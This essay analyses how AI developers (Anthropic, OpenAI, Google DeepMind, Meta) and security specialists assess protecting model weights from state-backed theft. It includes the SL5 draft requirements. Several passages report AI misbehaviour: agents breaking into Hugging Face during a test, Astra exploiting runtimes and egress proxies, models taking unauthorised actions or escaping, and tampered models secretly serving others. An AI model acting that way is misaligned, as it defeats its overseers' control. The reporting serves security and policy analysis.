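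Governments had also not responded as the company had hoped. Anthropic wrote that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions had made little headway at the US federal level. It recalled that it had counted on governments from the start because it thought some of the later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company. Anthropic wrote this two and a half years later, but it is consistent with the 2023 blog post, in which the company asked for close cooperation with government.

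The remaining reason was that the higher safeguards were difficult to achieve. The company quoted RAND on SL5 to illustrate this. It said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but that doing so would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

RAND's SL5 finding supports only part of this argument. Anthropic had not fully defined ASL-4, and protection from state-backed programmes could have meant SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. The announcement does not mention SL4, so it is unclear whether Anthropic thought that level was also impossible or just not worth the expense.

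The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic puts its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding public goals against which it grades itself. The most ambitious security goal among the announcement's examples is to start "moonshot R&D" projects that look for unconventional ways to protect information. Another is to develop a largely automated way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting them. Anthropic also wants to keep central records of its important development work and use AI to search them for signs of security threats and of misconduct by insiders, whether human or AI.

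None of these examples commits Anthropic to withstanding a particular class of attacker by a particular date. The company must also publish partly redacted Risk Reports every three to six months that discuss any gap between its own security and what it recommends for the industry. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances.

### Karnofsky's account of the change

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025 and led the work on it. On the day of the release, he published his own explanation and said he was not speaking for the company. His explanation is more direct about states than the official announcement.

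Karnofsky wrote that people generally understood the old policy to require protection from state-backed programmes once models reached certain thresholds for helping with weapons of mass destruction or automating AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have state-resistant security by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar, for example by offering models only in very limited settings.

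Karnofsky's claim is about how long a defence would take and what a lab would have to give up for it. He did not argue that no defence could ever work, and his timetable is close to that of people who think one could. Two years from his post would be early 2028, and the task force behind the SL5 draft standard is aiming for 2028 or 2029. If it meets the later date, its defences will arrive about a year after the capabilities that Anthropic's leaders thought they might have. The task force also accepts restrictions on training and customer service of the kind that Karnofsky thought would amount to a pause.

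He did not think Anthropic should accept such a delay on its own, because some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity. He had made the same argument in July 2025, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, predicting that rivals would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal and find it easier to recruit. He thought a pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed the public into action, but he expected a long period in which a company could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. He thought people would regard Anthropic as crying wolf if it stopped during that period. He accepted that a pause by one company could be right in some future circumstances, but did not want Anthropic to promise one.

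Karnofsky also described how the old promise had affected work inside the company. The goal for ASL-3 had been demanding but within reach, and people worked on it urgently. The goals for ASL-4 were so distant that the choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste effort and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He said there was also enormous pressure to conclude that a model lacked the dangerous capabilities, because finding them would have obliged the company to pause or slow down. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure.

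Outsiders could hardly have learned this any other way, and it weakens the case for strict promises. If a capability test triggers a security requirement that a company cannot meet, the company has a reason to find that its model lacks the capability. That could also be an argument for having someone else run the test.

Karnofsky had strong reasons to defend the change. He was responsible for it, and 80,000 Hours noted that his wife's position gave him a big financial stake in Anthropic's success. The old promise could have stopped the company from training new models, so dropping it protected the business. But a senior employee writing that the company cannot soon protect its main asset from hostile states does not help its reputation. His estimate of the difficulty also agrees with RAND's, which he cited. Apart from the company staff whom RAND consulted, nobody behind that estimate had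 a stake in Anthropic's policy. His interests matter more for his conclusion that a pause would do no good, because it rests on his own political judgement.

### "I told you so"

In his reply to Karnofsky, Habryka wrote "I told you so". He said Anthropic employees had told him for several years that the company was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. He had answered that the goal was unachievable and that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. He said almost every employee he spoke to dismissed this, and many told him to defer to Clinton, who they said believed the company was on track.

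Habryka was right about what would happen to the policy. His account of the conversations is harder to judge, because they were private and he reported Clinton's view secondhand. In public interviews from those years, Clinton told VentureBeat how much he worried about the weights and Joseph told 80,000 Hours what each level was for, but neither predicted that Anthropic could stop a top-tier state. If Habryka's account is accurate, employees were more confident in private than their colleagues were in interviews.

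He argued that attackers have had the advantage in computer security for decades, and that practically no large IT project has been able to withstand states. Nevo's observation that states have failed to get some secrets counts against the strongest form of this view, though those secrets may have been much easier to isolate than a model that customers use over the internet.

Habryka also thought that Anthropic's confidence had misled people outside the company. When people told him that the United States had to build powerful AI before China did, he said that China would steal the weights. They replied that it couldn't, because Anthropic had committed to preventing that. They took the company's promise as evidence that it could keep it. This was unsafe because Karnofsky, by his own account, had supported the goal without believing that companies could reach it on every timetable.

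Some readers of the exchange thought that Anthropic's government work proved Habryka wrong. One argued that because the US government uses Claude to process classified information, there must already be servers secure enough for the weights. Others replied that the copies on classified networks were probably reasonably secure, but that the same weights also sat in ordinary data centres connected to the internet. Anthropic could remove those copies only by closing its consumer product and losing nearly all of its income. RAND makes the same point, that one poorly protected copy undoes the protection of the rest.

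The reader who had raised the objection then made a narrower claim, that a company could do its most advanced AI research on protected servers and keep the resulting model there. The reply was that this was not yet feasible, because building enough secure infrastructure would delay frontier training by months, if not years. Another participant doubted that even the controls for top secret material would be enough, since states steal classified information fairly regularly. No one in the discussion offered measurements. The classified deployments are evidence that a copy of a finished model can run in a secure facility, but they provide little evidence about whether a company could train a frontier model in one, or about the safety of the copies that serve the public.

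### Belief about the difficulty

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that when he first promoted responsible scaling policies, he already thought it unachievable to secure weights against states if transformative AI arrived very soon. For him, at least, the 2026 rewrite only partly reflected a new discovery of how hard it is to stop a state. He had supported the goal anyway because powerful AI might take longer to arrive, and because companies knew better than he did what they could manage and would object to requirements they could not meet. Even an unreachable goal seemed useful to him if it led people to agree that such security was desirable and to start working towards it.

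He did become more pessimistic. He wrote that he now had a better sense of how difficult it was to protect weights from the strongest attackers. In 2023 he thought a company could probably match the NSA with enough effort. In 2026 he wrote that if weights became a top target for the best-resourced states, the necessary measures would be extreme and, in the near term, incompatible with developing AI quickly. The two statements can both be true, because the first had no deadline. His view changed mainly because powerful models seemed close while the defences were still years away.

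The views of other staff are less clear. Joseph conceded in 2024 that adequate security might prove impossible for a model Anthropic wanted to train. The employees Habryka described were apparently much more hopeful. Anthropic probably never had a single view of the difficulty for the rewrite to reverse.

### The priority given to weights

In 2023 Clinton worried most about the weights, and Karnofsky thought almost every good future for AI required that nobody with bad intentions steal them. By July 2025 Karnofsky was considering putting less emphasis on keeping attackers from getting a company's secrets (confidentiality) and more on keeping them from tampering with its systems (integrity). An attacker could, for instance, hide instructions in a model so that it secretly serves someone else.

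In the argument he gave 80,000 Hours, ten companies have about equally capable models. If three of them become impossible to steal from, a state will steal from one of the other seven, so there is little benefit to safety until all ten are secure. If the state has an even chance of success against each company and tries them all, it gets at least one model with a probability of 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9 percent. With three of the companies perfectly protected, the probability is still 1 − 0.5^7, or about 99.2 percent. With sabotage, however, each company that protects its model does some good even if others do not. If attackers have tampered with seven models, the three they could not reach are extremely valuable because people still have some AI they can trust.

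The argument is sound as long as the models are similar. If one company is well ahead, its model is the one worth stealing, and good protection at that company alone can keep the state from getting something it cannot get elsewhere. Karnofsky mentioned the worry that a lead in AI will reinforce itself until one company is far ahead. He acknowledged that many measures help with both problems, so a company would not have to choose entirely between them. He also repeated that he was not a security expert.

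In the same interview he gave weight security as an example of an unreasonable commitment. Companies had linked it to the danger that a lone terrorist might use a model to make a biological weapon. He thought it unlikely that such a person would steal the weights, retrain the model and run it privately, since anyone with the resources to do that would probably have an easier way to cause harm. He did not address whether a more capable thief might steal the weights and publish them. A terrorist could then obtain a public copy, as anyone could after Meta's Llama leaked in 2023.

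In his 2026 account, he also criticized Anthropic's own choices. He said the company's focus on weights, and on egress controls in particular, may have led it to neglect the many small, less glamorous improvements that protect against all kinds of attack. He still called the security of weights extremely important and thought the egress controls had been a fairly good bet. The policy had also helped with staffing. He recalled in 2025 that when Anthropic first adopted it, the security team said it could not comply without more people, and the company gave it more.

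This change of priority reflects a judgement about where effort does the most good. It does not follow from the belief that weights are hard to protect, because a company that believed this could choose to spend more on protecting them. The change also makes Anthropic's later statements harder to interpret. If the company now does less to keep a top-tier state from stealing its weights, it may think the task is hopeless in the time available, or that the money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

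### What Anthropic was willing to promise

The clearest change was in the company's commitments. In 2024 Joseph said he would refuse to train a model in breach of the policy, and that his team would refuse if he asked them to. He could not picture anyone persuading Anthropic to skip the policy for one model because there was money at stake. Nobody is known to have tried, but the company did change the policy for all its models, openly and before any of them had clearly reached the higher thresholds.

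Karnofsky said that he and METR had never intended such policies to guarantee that a company would stop on its own. METR's original proposal suggested a clause allowing a company to continue if less careful rivals were pressing ahead, provided it openly admitted the danger. Anthropic's policy contained such an exception, and the company had always reserved the right to revise the whole policy. But he accepted that people could easily have taken the policy for a firm promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

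Habryka thought this understated what had happened. In his experience, employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. He cited a 2023 exchange in which Hubinger accused a critic of not having read the policy. Habryka argued that a company that can revise a promise whenever it likes has not promised anything. Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had been answering only the complaint that the policy did not say when Anthropic would pause. He said that the policy did say so, and that he had not claimed it would never change. He added that the case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely.

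Hubinger was right about the literal point, but the critic had wanted to know under what conditions Anthropic would stop, and a policy that the company can amend does not settle that. Karnofsky answered the charge that Anthropic could change its policy at any time by saying that this revision had taken a year of hard work. That shows the old commitment had some force inside the company, though not enough to keep Anthropic from dropping it before it would have required a sacrifice.

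Karnofsky did not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one, and he thought it better for companies to admit that. He hoped that public goals staff could meet would produce more security than a threat to stop training that nobody expected the company to carry out, but he conceded that this was an open question. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop developing a sufficiently dangerous model if it failed to secure the model. Under the new one, it may continue, but it has to explain in a Risk Report why it did so, how its safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

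## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta say, and what a former OpenAI researcher answers

Anthropic promised to protect its models from states and later withdrew the promise. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta promised less. OpenAI has described its defences at length without saying which attackers they are meant to stop, and Google DeepMind has recommended security levels below SL5. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that stealing models is easy. The companies' best-known critic on this subject is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024.

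### OpenAI in 2024: weights that have to stay online

In March 2024 OpenAI sent comments to the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, which had asked about models whose weights anyone can download. The comments discuss states misusing OpenAI's service, not stealing from it. OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI could do this only because the hackers had to send their requests to its servers. With the weights, they could have run the model on their own hardware.

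OpenAI was discussing weights that a developer releases on purpose. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, though OpenAI did not say so or estimate how likely a theft was. It predicted that the abilities of the best models "will eventually proliferate widely" as methods spread and more countries obtain computing power. It therefore wanted society to prepare, for example by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If OpenAI was right, protecting weights can only give society more time to prepare.

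Five weeks later OpenAI discussed theft directly in a blog post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024). The company wrote that "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims" were pursuing AI and that it defended against them every day. The phrase suggests foreign intelligence services, but OpenAI named no country and did not say how capable an attacker it expected to stop.

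The post's main argument is that weights are harder to protect than other valuable files because they have to be online. Owners of cryptocurrency wallets can keep them offline, and the organisations that vouch for websites' identities can do the same with their most important keys. But weights are worth little unless a machine is running them. Customers' requests must reach the machines that hold the weights, and researchers need weights on the clusters where they train new models. Each connection gives an attacker a possible way in. Encrypting the stored file is not enough, because the machine must decrypt the weights to use them.

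OpenAI's first proposal was to move the encryption into the AI chips. The weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip, and each chip would have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt a model for one particular group of chips. A thief who copied the file from storage could not use it without also defeating the chips' protection. But OpenAI wrote that success was "far from given". The first versions for AI chips were only just reaching the market, and similar technology on ordinary processors had had security flaws. In a later filing with the NTIA, *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth*, OpenAI still called the technology promising but nascent, with limitations that made it less suitable for training and running models.

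OpenAI also wanted stronger isolation, though it distrusted the word "airgap", which usually means a network with no outside connection, because someone needs access to manage the machines. It preferred systems that could work cut off from the internet when handling the most sensitive tasks. It also wanted to protect weights from the cloud companies that host them, since an attacker might recruit a data centre technician or steal an engineer's password. For physical security, it proposed two-person rules, bans on bringing in storage devices, and research into remote "kill switches" that could isolate a site or wipe its data. Its remaining proposals were audits designed for AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and continued research and testing.

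In this post, OpenAI promised to work on security but did not guarantee a result. It wrote that "there is no perfect security" and that the controls must therefore back one another up and make attacks harder. It set no date for having the six measures in place. Several of them resemble what RAND asked for at SL4 later the same month, so OpenAI's engineers seem to have had a similar idea of what strong protection involves. In June, OpenAI published an outline of the security architecture of its research supercomputers and appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board.

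### Security in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to tailor its security to any model with a "high" or "critical" level of risk "to prevent model exfiltration" (theft of the model). The promise doesn't specify which attackers the security must stop, so it is impossible to say whether OpenAI has kept it.

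The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* contains a longer list of security practices, which OpenAI requires for any model that reaches High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. They include several layers of defence, strict limits on access, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. The practices should protect against "external and internal adversaries", a phrase that covers everyone from an amateur to an OC5 operation.

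OpenAI says its practices align with established standards such as ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services. Auditors can use such standards to check that a company has certain controls. Passing an audit is useful evidence that a company can resist ordinary attackers, but it does not show that the controls would withstand a top-priority operation by a state.

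The framework also has a higher threshold, Critical, which requires safeguards while a model is still in development. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

Like Anthropic's old policy, the framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's leadership decides whether safeguards are sufficient and can do so without the internal safety group, but the board can reverse the decision.

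In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, OpenAI says it encrypts the weights of unreleased models in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, limits how fast staff can query the model's parameters, and screens employees and contractors. It does not name a class of attacker there either. In a paper on its partnerships with other countries, OpenAI acknowledged that some advanced models might be too risky to deploy in certain environments, but it has not said publicly which environments would be safe from a top-tier state.

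### What changed for GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking abilities, was at the Critical level under its rules. It introduced stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

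Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold and that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the model use it covered. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks. It had given up some of the velocity that Will DePue had said AI leaders could not sacrifice. This shows that a leading company can accept a delay of weeks when it thinks the danger is immediate. The defences that RAND and the SL5 task force describe would probably require much more than a delay of weeks.

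OpenAI was mainly worried about a model getting out, and much of the new isolation was meant to prevent that. Shortly before, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Some of the isolation should also hinder thieves, since a limit on outgoing traffic slows down any attempt to copy the weights. It does nothing about a recruited employee with legitimate access to the weights, or a chip that someone tampered with before delivery.

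On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm: malicious people might use it, or it might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. It also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. *Path to Astra* does not list theft of the weights as a separate risk, although a state that stole them would escape most of OpenAI's protections against malicious users, including these two.

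OpenAI briefly covered theft in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long safety report it published at the launch two days later. It listed encryption of the model's saved copies, restrictions on outgoing traffic, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and "dedicated detections and controls to mitigate model-weight exfiltration". With "mitigate", OpenAI again committed to effort but not to a result. However, the public report is a summary, and OpenAI withheld details that might help attackers. The internal version may well discuss states, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has no standard for defending against them or has one it keeps secret.

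The system card includes test results that bear on how hard OpenAI's systems would be to break into. The company gave Astra 22 targets based on the kinds of software it uses internally. Astra broke into ten of them, including four of the five runtimes (software that executes code) and one of the three proxies that control outgoing traffic. The previous model had broken into one. All but one of the flaws in the test were previously unknown. OpenAI stressed that its security does not depend on this software, because further barriers surround it. The result still supports Sella Nevo's warning that a state may hold a stock of undisclosed flaws, because a single model found several in the kinds of software OpenAI uses.

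The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. These results are modest evidence that careful hardening still works, at least against an AI working on its own. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If so, a developer with the best model might find its own security flaws before an attacker does, unless the attacker has a comparable model, which it could get by stealing the weights.

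### The 2023 intrusion

In July 2024, Cade Metz of the New York Times reported in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. The hacker copied details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

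Executives told employees about the hack at a company meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a national security threat and did not inform the FBI.

The incident is poor evidence about the safety of weights, since OpenAI kept them elsewhere and the hacker apparently did not reach them. It does suggest that research methods were exposed, because if one person acting alone could read the staff's technical discussions, an intelligence service could have too. OpenAI's confidence about who the hacker was is harder to assess, because states sometimes work through people who appear to be independent criminals, and the FBI would have been better placed than a young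 company to check. The public learned of the break-in more than a year later and only through a newspaper, which is another reason not to infer much from the lack of announced thefts.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to keep foreign actors from stealing weights or important research secrets. He said he showed it to several colleagues and some of the company's leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, by his account, there was a major security incident, and he sent the memo to some board members.

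According to Aschenbrenner, the leadership was angry that he had gone to the board. HR gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He said that when OpenAI fired him in April 2024, it told him the memo was the reason he was not just getting another warning.

The company's stated reason was a leak. Aschenbrenner said this meant a document about the safety and security measures that AI developers would need in future, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive first and that sharing such drafts was normal at the company. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

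An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they had not led to his departure. She disputed his description of the company's security and said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident, and reported it to the board, before he joined.

This last point makes the dates hard to reconcile. If Aschenbrenner wrote his memo as an employee and an incident followed some weeks later, that incident cannot have been the break-in that OpenAI said it had dealt with before he arrived. Either there were two incidents or one side has the sequence wrong. Metz wrote that the memo came after the break-in, which fits both possibilities. Only the people involved know what OpenAI told Aschenbrenner when it dismissed him.

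Whether OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner fairly has little bearing on whether his assessment was right. But employees who believe he lost his job over a security warning have a reason to keep their own doubts to themselves, so the shortage of public criticism from current staff doesn't show that they are satisfied with security.

### The argument of "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay predicting that AI could match human researchers by about 2027. In a chapter on security, he argued that the leading laboratories treated it as an afterthought and were in effect handing their most important secrets to the Chinese government. He was criticising their defences as they stood in 2024 and did not claim that no defence could work.

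He separated weights from what he called algorithmic secrets, the improvements in method that let a developer get more from the same computing power. He considered the secrets more urgent because the labs were then making the discoveries that future systems would depend on, and hundreds of people knew about them. He thought the theft of weights would become disastrous once a model could do AI research by itself and a thief could use it for the same purpose. Two years later, RAND reached a similar conclusion about how difficult it is to protect methods.

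Aschenbrenner also explained why companies would not solve the problem voluntarily. If good security slows a laboratory's research by 10 percent, a company that adopts it alone falls behind its American rivals, even though all of them would benefit if they all adopted it. The United States would then keep 90 percent of its progress to itself, whereas without security it may keep none of its lead, because China can copy everything. The 10 percent is his illustration, and the comparison assumes that the thefts would otherwise succeed and that China could use what it stole.

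The defences he wanted were much like SL5. They included data centres with no outside connections and the physical security of a military base, secure rooms for all research staff, vetting and continuous monitoring of employees, close inspection of the hardware supply chain, and intensive testing by the NSA. He thought only the government had the experience and authority to do this, and noted that even Microsoft had failed to keep state hackers out. He believed the task was feasible with government help. But some of the work would take years, so he thought the companies had to begin at once. He largely agreed with RAND on the difficulty and the remedy, but was far more certain about how soon it would matter.

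He knew how OpenAI worked until the spring of 2024 and had evidently thought hard about its weaknesses, but he was not a security specialist and had no special access to intelligence about China. He also had a grievance against the company and had just founded an investment firm based on his expectation of rapid progress in AI. Neither would have much affected his memo, which he wrote months before he was dismissed. The memo is not public, so readers have to rely on his description of it.

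OpenAI's May 2024 post supports some of the former researcher's engineering claims. The company wrote that protecting advanced AI would require new hardware, stronger isolation and better safeguards against insiders, and that some of the technology was not ready. It disagreed with him about the quality of its existing defences, but later moved in the direction he had recommended. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put much of its proprietary technology on isolated offline machines, introduced fingerprint checks in its offices, blocked internet connections by default and restricted knowledge of sensitive projects to fewer employees. These steps suggest that the company saw considerable room for improvement, though they do not prove that its security was inadequate when he complained.

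### Google DeepMind

Google began with an advantage because it had been defending itself against state hackers long before it trained frontier models. In February 2024, Patel asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about the security of weights. Hassabis said he felt fairly good about it. He said DeepMind had Google's corporate defences, which he considered the best in the world, and added its own protections behind them. He also said DeepMind could not be complacent and might want isolated networks and other well-known security measures within three to five years.

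Hassabis was comparing Google with other companies. Three months later, in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind compared its defences with what states can do. The framework set out five levels of security, from 0 to 4, and labelled the lowest, which consisted of ordinary industry controls, "status quo". Aschenbrenner took this as an admission that the AI laboratory with probably the best security was at level 0, while trying to stop the most capable states would need level 4. That is a natural reading of the label, and it is compatible with what Hassabis said, since the best corporate defences may still rank low on a scale that goes up to top-priority state operations.

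Google DeepMind replaced this scale with RAND's in February 2025. The new version recommended about SL2 for a model that could help people with few resources make biological weapons, on the grounds that such people were unlikely to be able to steal it. It recommended SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of a research team. These recommendations are more specific than anything in OpenAI's published framework. But SL4 is not meant to hold against OC5 operations, the kind a state would mount to steal a model that automates AI research.

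These levels are recommendations, and Google DeepMind argued that one company's security does much less good for society if the others do not adopt the same measures. It called on all frontier developers to raise their standards together. Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument a few months later, pointing out that a state can steal from whichever company is the easiest target.

Aschenbrenner argued that a company that invests heavily in security on its own bears the whole loss of speed, and Google DeepMind argued that the public gets only part of the benefit. Both are reasons for a rule that applies to all companies. But each company can also use Google DeepMind's argument to justify waiting for the others. Google has more control over its security than most companies because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it could build some of the protections that OpenAI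 was asking chip makers and cloud providers to develop.

### Meta

Meta, by contrast, gave its weights away. When it released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which responded to critics who said American companies should keep their models closed so that China could not have them. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies were nowhere near making such theft difficult.

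He concluded that if the models were closed, China would obtain them anyway, while American start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without. He preferred an open system in which leading companies worked closely with the US government and its allies, so that they could use each advance first.

The thumb drive is the weakest part of the argument, because a model small enough to fit on one can still be hard to steal. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion numbers, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That fits on a small drive, but a thief still has to reach the machine and get the data out. If outgoing data were limited to 100 kilobytes per second, copying the model out would take about 94 days.

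Zuckerberg's claim about companies' defences in 2024 was sounder. Nevo and Aschenbrenner thought much the same, but neither wanted open release. Weak security supports his conclusion only if companies can't fix it. If they can, the same evidence could equally support improving security. Open release also gives a model to everyone at once, including criminals who could never have stolen it and states that would rather not use one of their best operations to steal it. Theft by China would have given the model to one government, which might have kept it secret.

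Zuckerberg was well informed about how technology companies operate, since he ran one that guarded valuable systems of its own. He also had a commercial reason to believe what he wrote. Meta earned its money from advertising and did not depend on selling access to Llama, and an open model weakened competitors that did sell access. If theft by states was inevitable, one of the main objections to releasing Llama openly no longer applied.

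Meta soon allowed for keeping some models closed. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 said that the company would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack. For the most dangerous category, Meta would stop development, restrict access to a few experts and protect the model from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". This is another promise of effort, unusually frank in letting business costs limit the protection. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

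By 2026 Meta's leading models were closed, so his 2024 argument applied to Meta itself. If models were as easy to steal as he had said, keeping the weights private would not keep them from China. Meta could answer that its defences had improved, or that it had closed the models to earn money or to keep them from less capable attackers. These would all be sensible reasons, but only better defences would address his point about espionage.

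## Security specialists who think state-resistant protection can be built, and those who doubt it

Security specialists broadly agree that AI companies cannot yet keep their weights from a state that has made stealing them a top priority. They disagree about whether a few years of hard work would change that. Most of those who have spoken about it at length think it would, and several are working on the defences. The doubters have written less, and some only under pseudonyms, but the optimists concede many of the doubters' points in their own documents.

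### Not on track, but solvable

Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, when it had two part-time members, and then ran Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he was still optimistic that they could do so. He thought that protecting weights required no new fundamental science, unlike alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. Engineers already know how to write secure code and build secure hardware for each part of a system, he argued, and a company mainly has to apply that knowledge everywhere.

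He did expect some new engineering. Recent phones have a separate security chip that keeps its secrets even after someone has broken into the rest of the phone, and he wanted similar chips for data centres. He repeated RAND's figure of five years for all this work but said he did not know enough to judge it. His rough guess was that reaching SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget. He expected few companies to pay that voluntarily, for the same competitive reason Aschenbrenner gave.

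In most of Ladish's examples, the attackers won. Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure contractors, and took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office. Customers of NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking tools to governments, could take over an iPhone by sending it a message, even if the owner never opened it. Lapsus$, which he described as little more than teenagers, got into Nvidia and Microsoft by tricking people. He concluded that the best state hackers can break into almost anything but have to choose their targets, because each attack is expensive and may expose their methods. He expected that states had already stolen weights or other important secrets from AI companies, though he did not name a case.

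He put most companies between SL2 and SL3. In *Security*, a talk given 15 months later, Lisa Thiergart (2025) thought most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, though a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. If both were right, the companies had made little progress in that time. But both estimates were informal, based on contacts with companies that do not publish this information.

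Thiergart, who leads the task force behind the SL5 draft standard, said the United States was not on track even to have the option of using SL5, and that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops. She believed the work was about three years late and had to happen within one to two years. She still thought it could be done, and was sure companies could at least make theft much more expensive.

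Sella Nevo reached a similar conclusion in 2025, a year after RAND published his study. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he wrote that the country would be "years away" from protecting AI systems against hostile states if its security suddenly depended on those systems. He said no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation. He proposed that the government build one, starting with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them. The full-scale version would cost tens of billions of dollars.

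All three wanted the government involved, and Ladish gave the most practical reasons. A company normally checks its defences by paying people to attack them, but hired testers are less skilled than the best state hackers and cannot legally plant spies or tamper with a supplier's products. Governments also have armed guards and can investigate job applicants in ways that employment law does not allow companies to. But he did not want to hand the whole task to the government. Hackers had broken into the NSA and the FBI too, and he thought most of the best defensive engineers worked at technology companies, which could pay them more.

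### What the SL5 draft would require

Thiergart's task force dated the first version of its standard March 2026. Thiergart wrote it with Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, and four others. About 100 people contributed to the technical work, including security engineers from frontier companies and government specialists. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's Jason Clinton, OpenAI's security chief Dane Stuckey and Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, among others, though this does not mean that those people endorse the text. Clinton and two others they thank had also advised RAND, so the draft is not an independent check on RAND's study.

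Under the draft, researchers experimenting on a protected model must enter a windowless area through interlocking doors, leaving all wireless devices outside. They write their programs on a network with no connection to the internet. The weights sit in a separate enclave within that network, where nobody may write or change code interactively. A program must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it can run there, and the AI chips check the signature. Results leave the enclave through hardware that limits how much data can pass. AI models may write and run their own experiments, but only on confined machines outside the enclave.

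Other rules address attacks that most companies never consider. Intelligence agencies can reconstruct data from the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, so racks holding protected models must have enclosures that weaken those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Traffic between buildings must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, because a state that knows a flaw in one may not know one in the other.

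The company sorts its staff into five levels of access, with deeper background checks at each level. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. The company screens them again every 13 months. The authors thought this was as close as a private employer could get to a government clearance.

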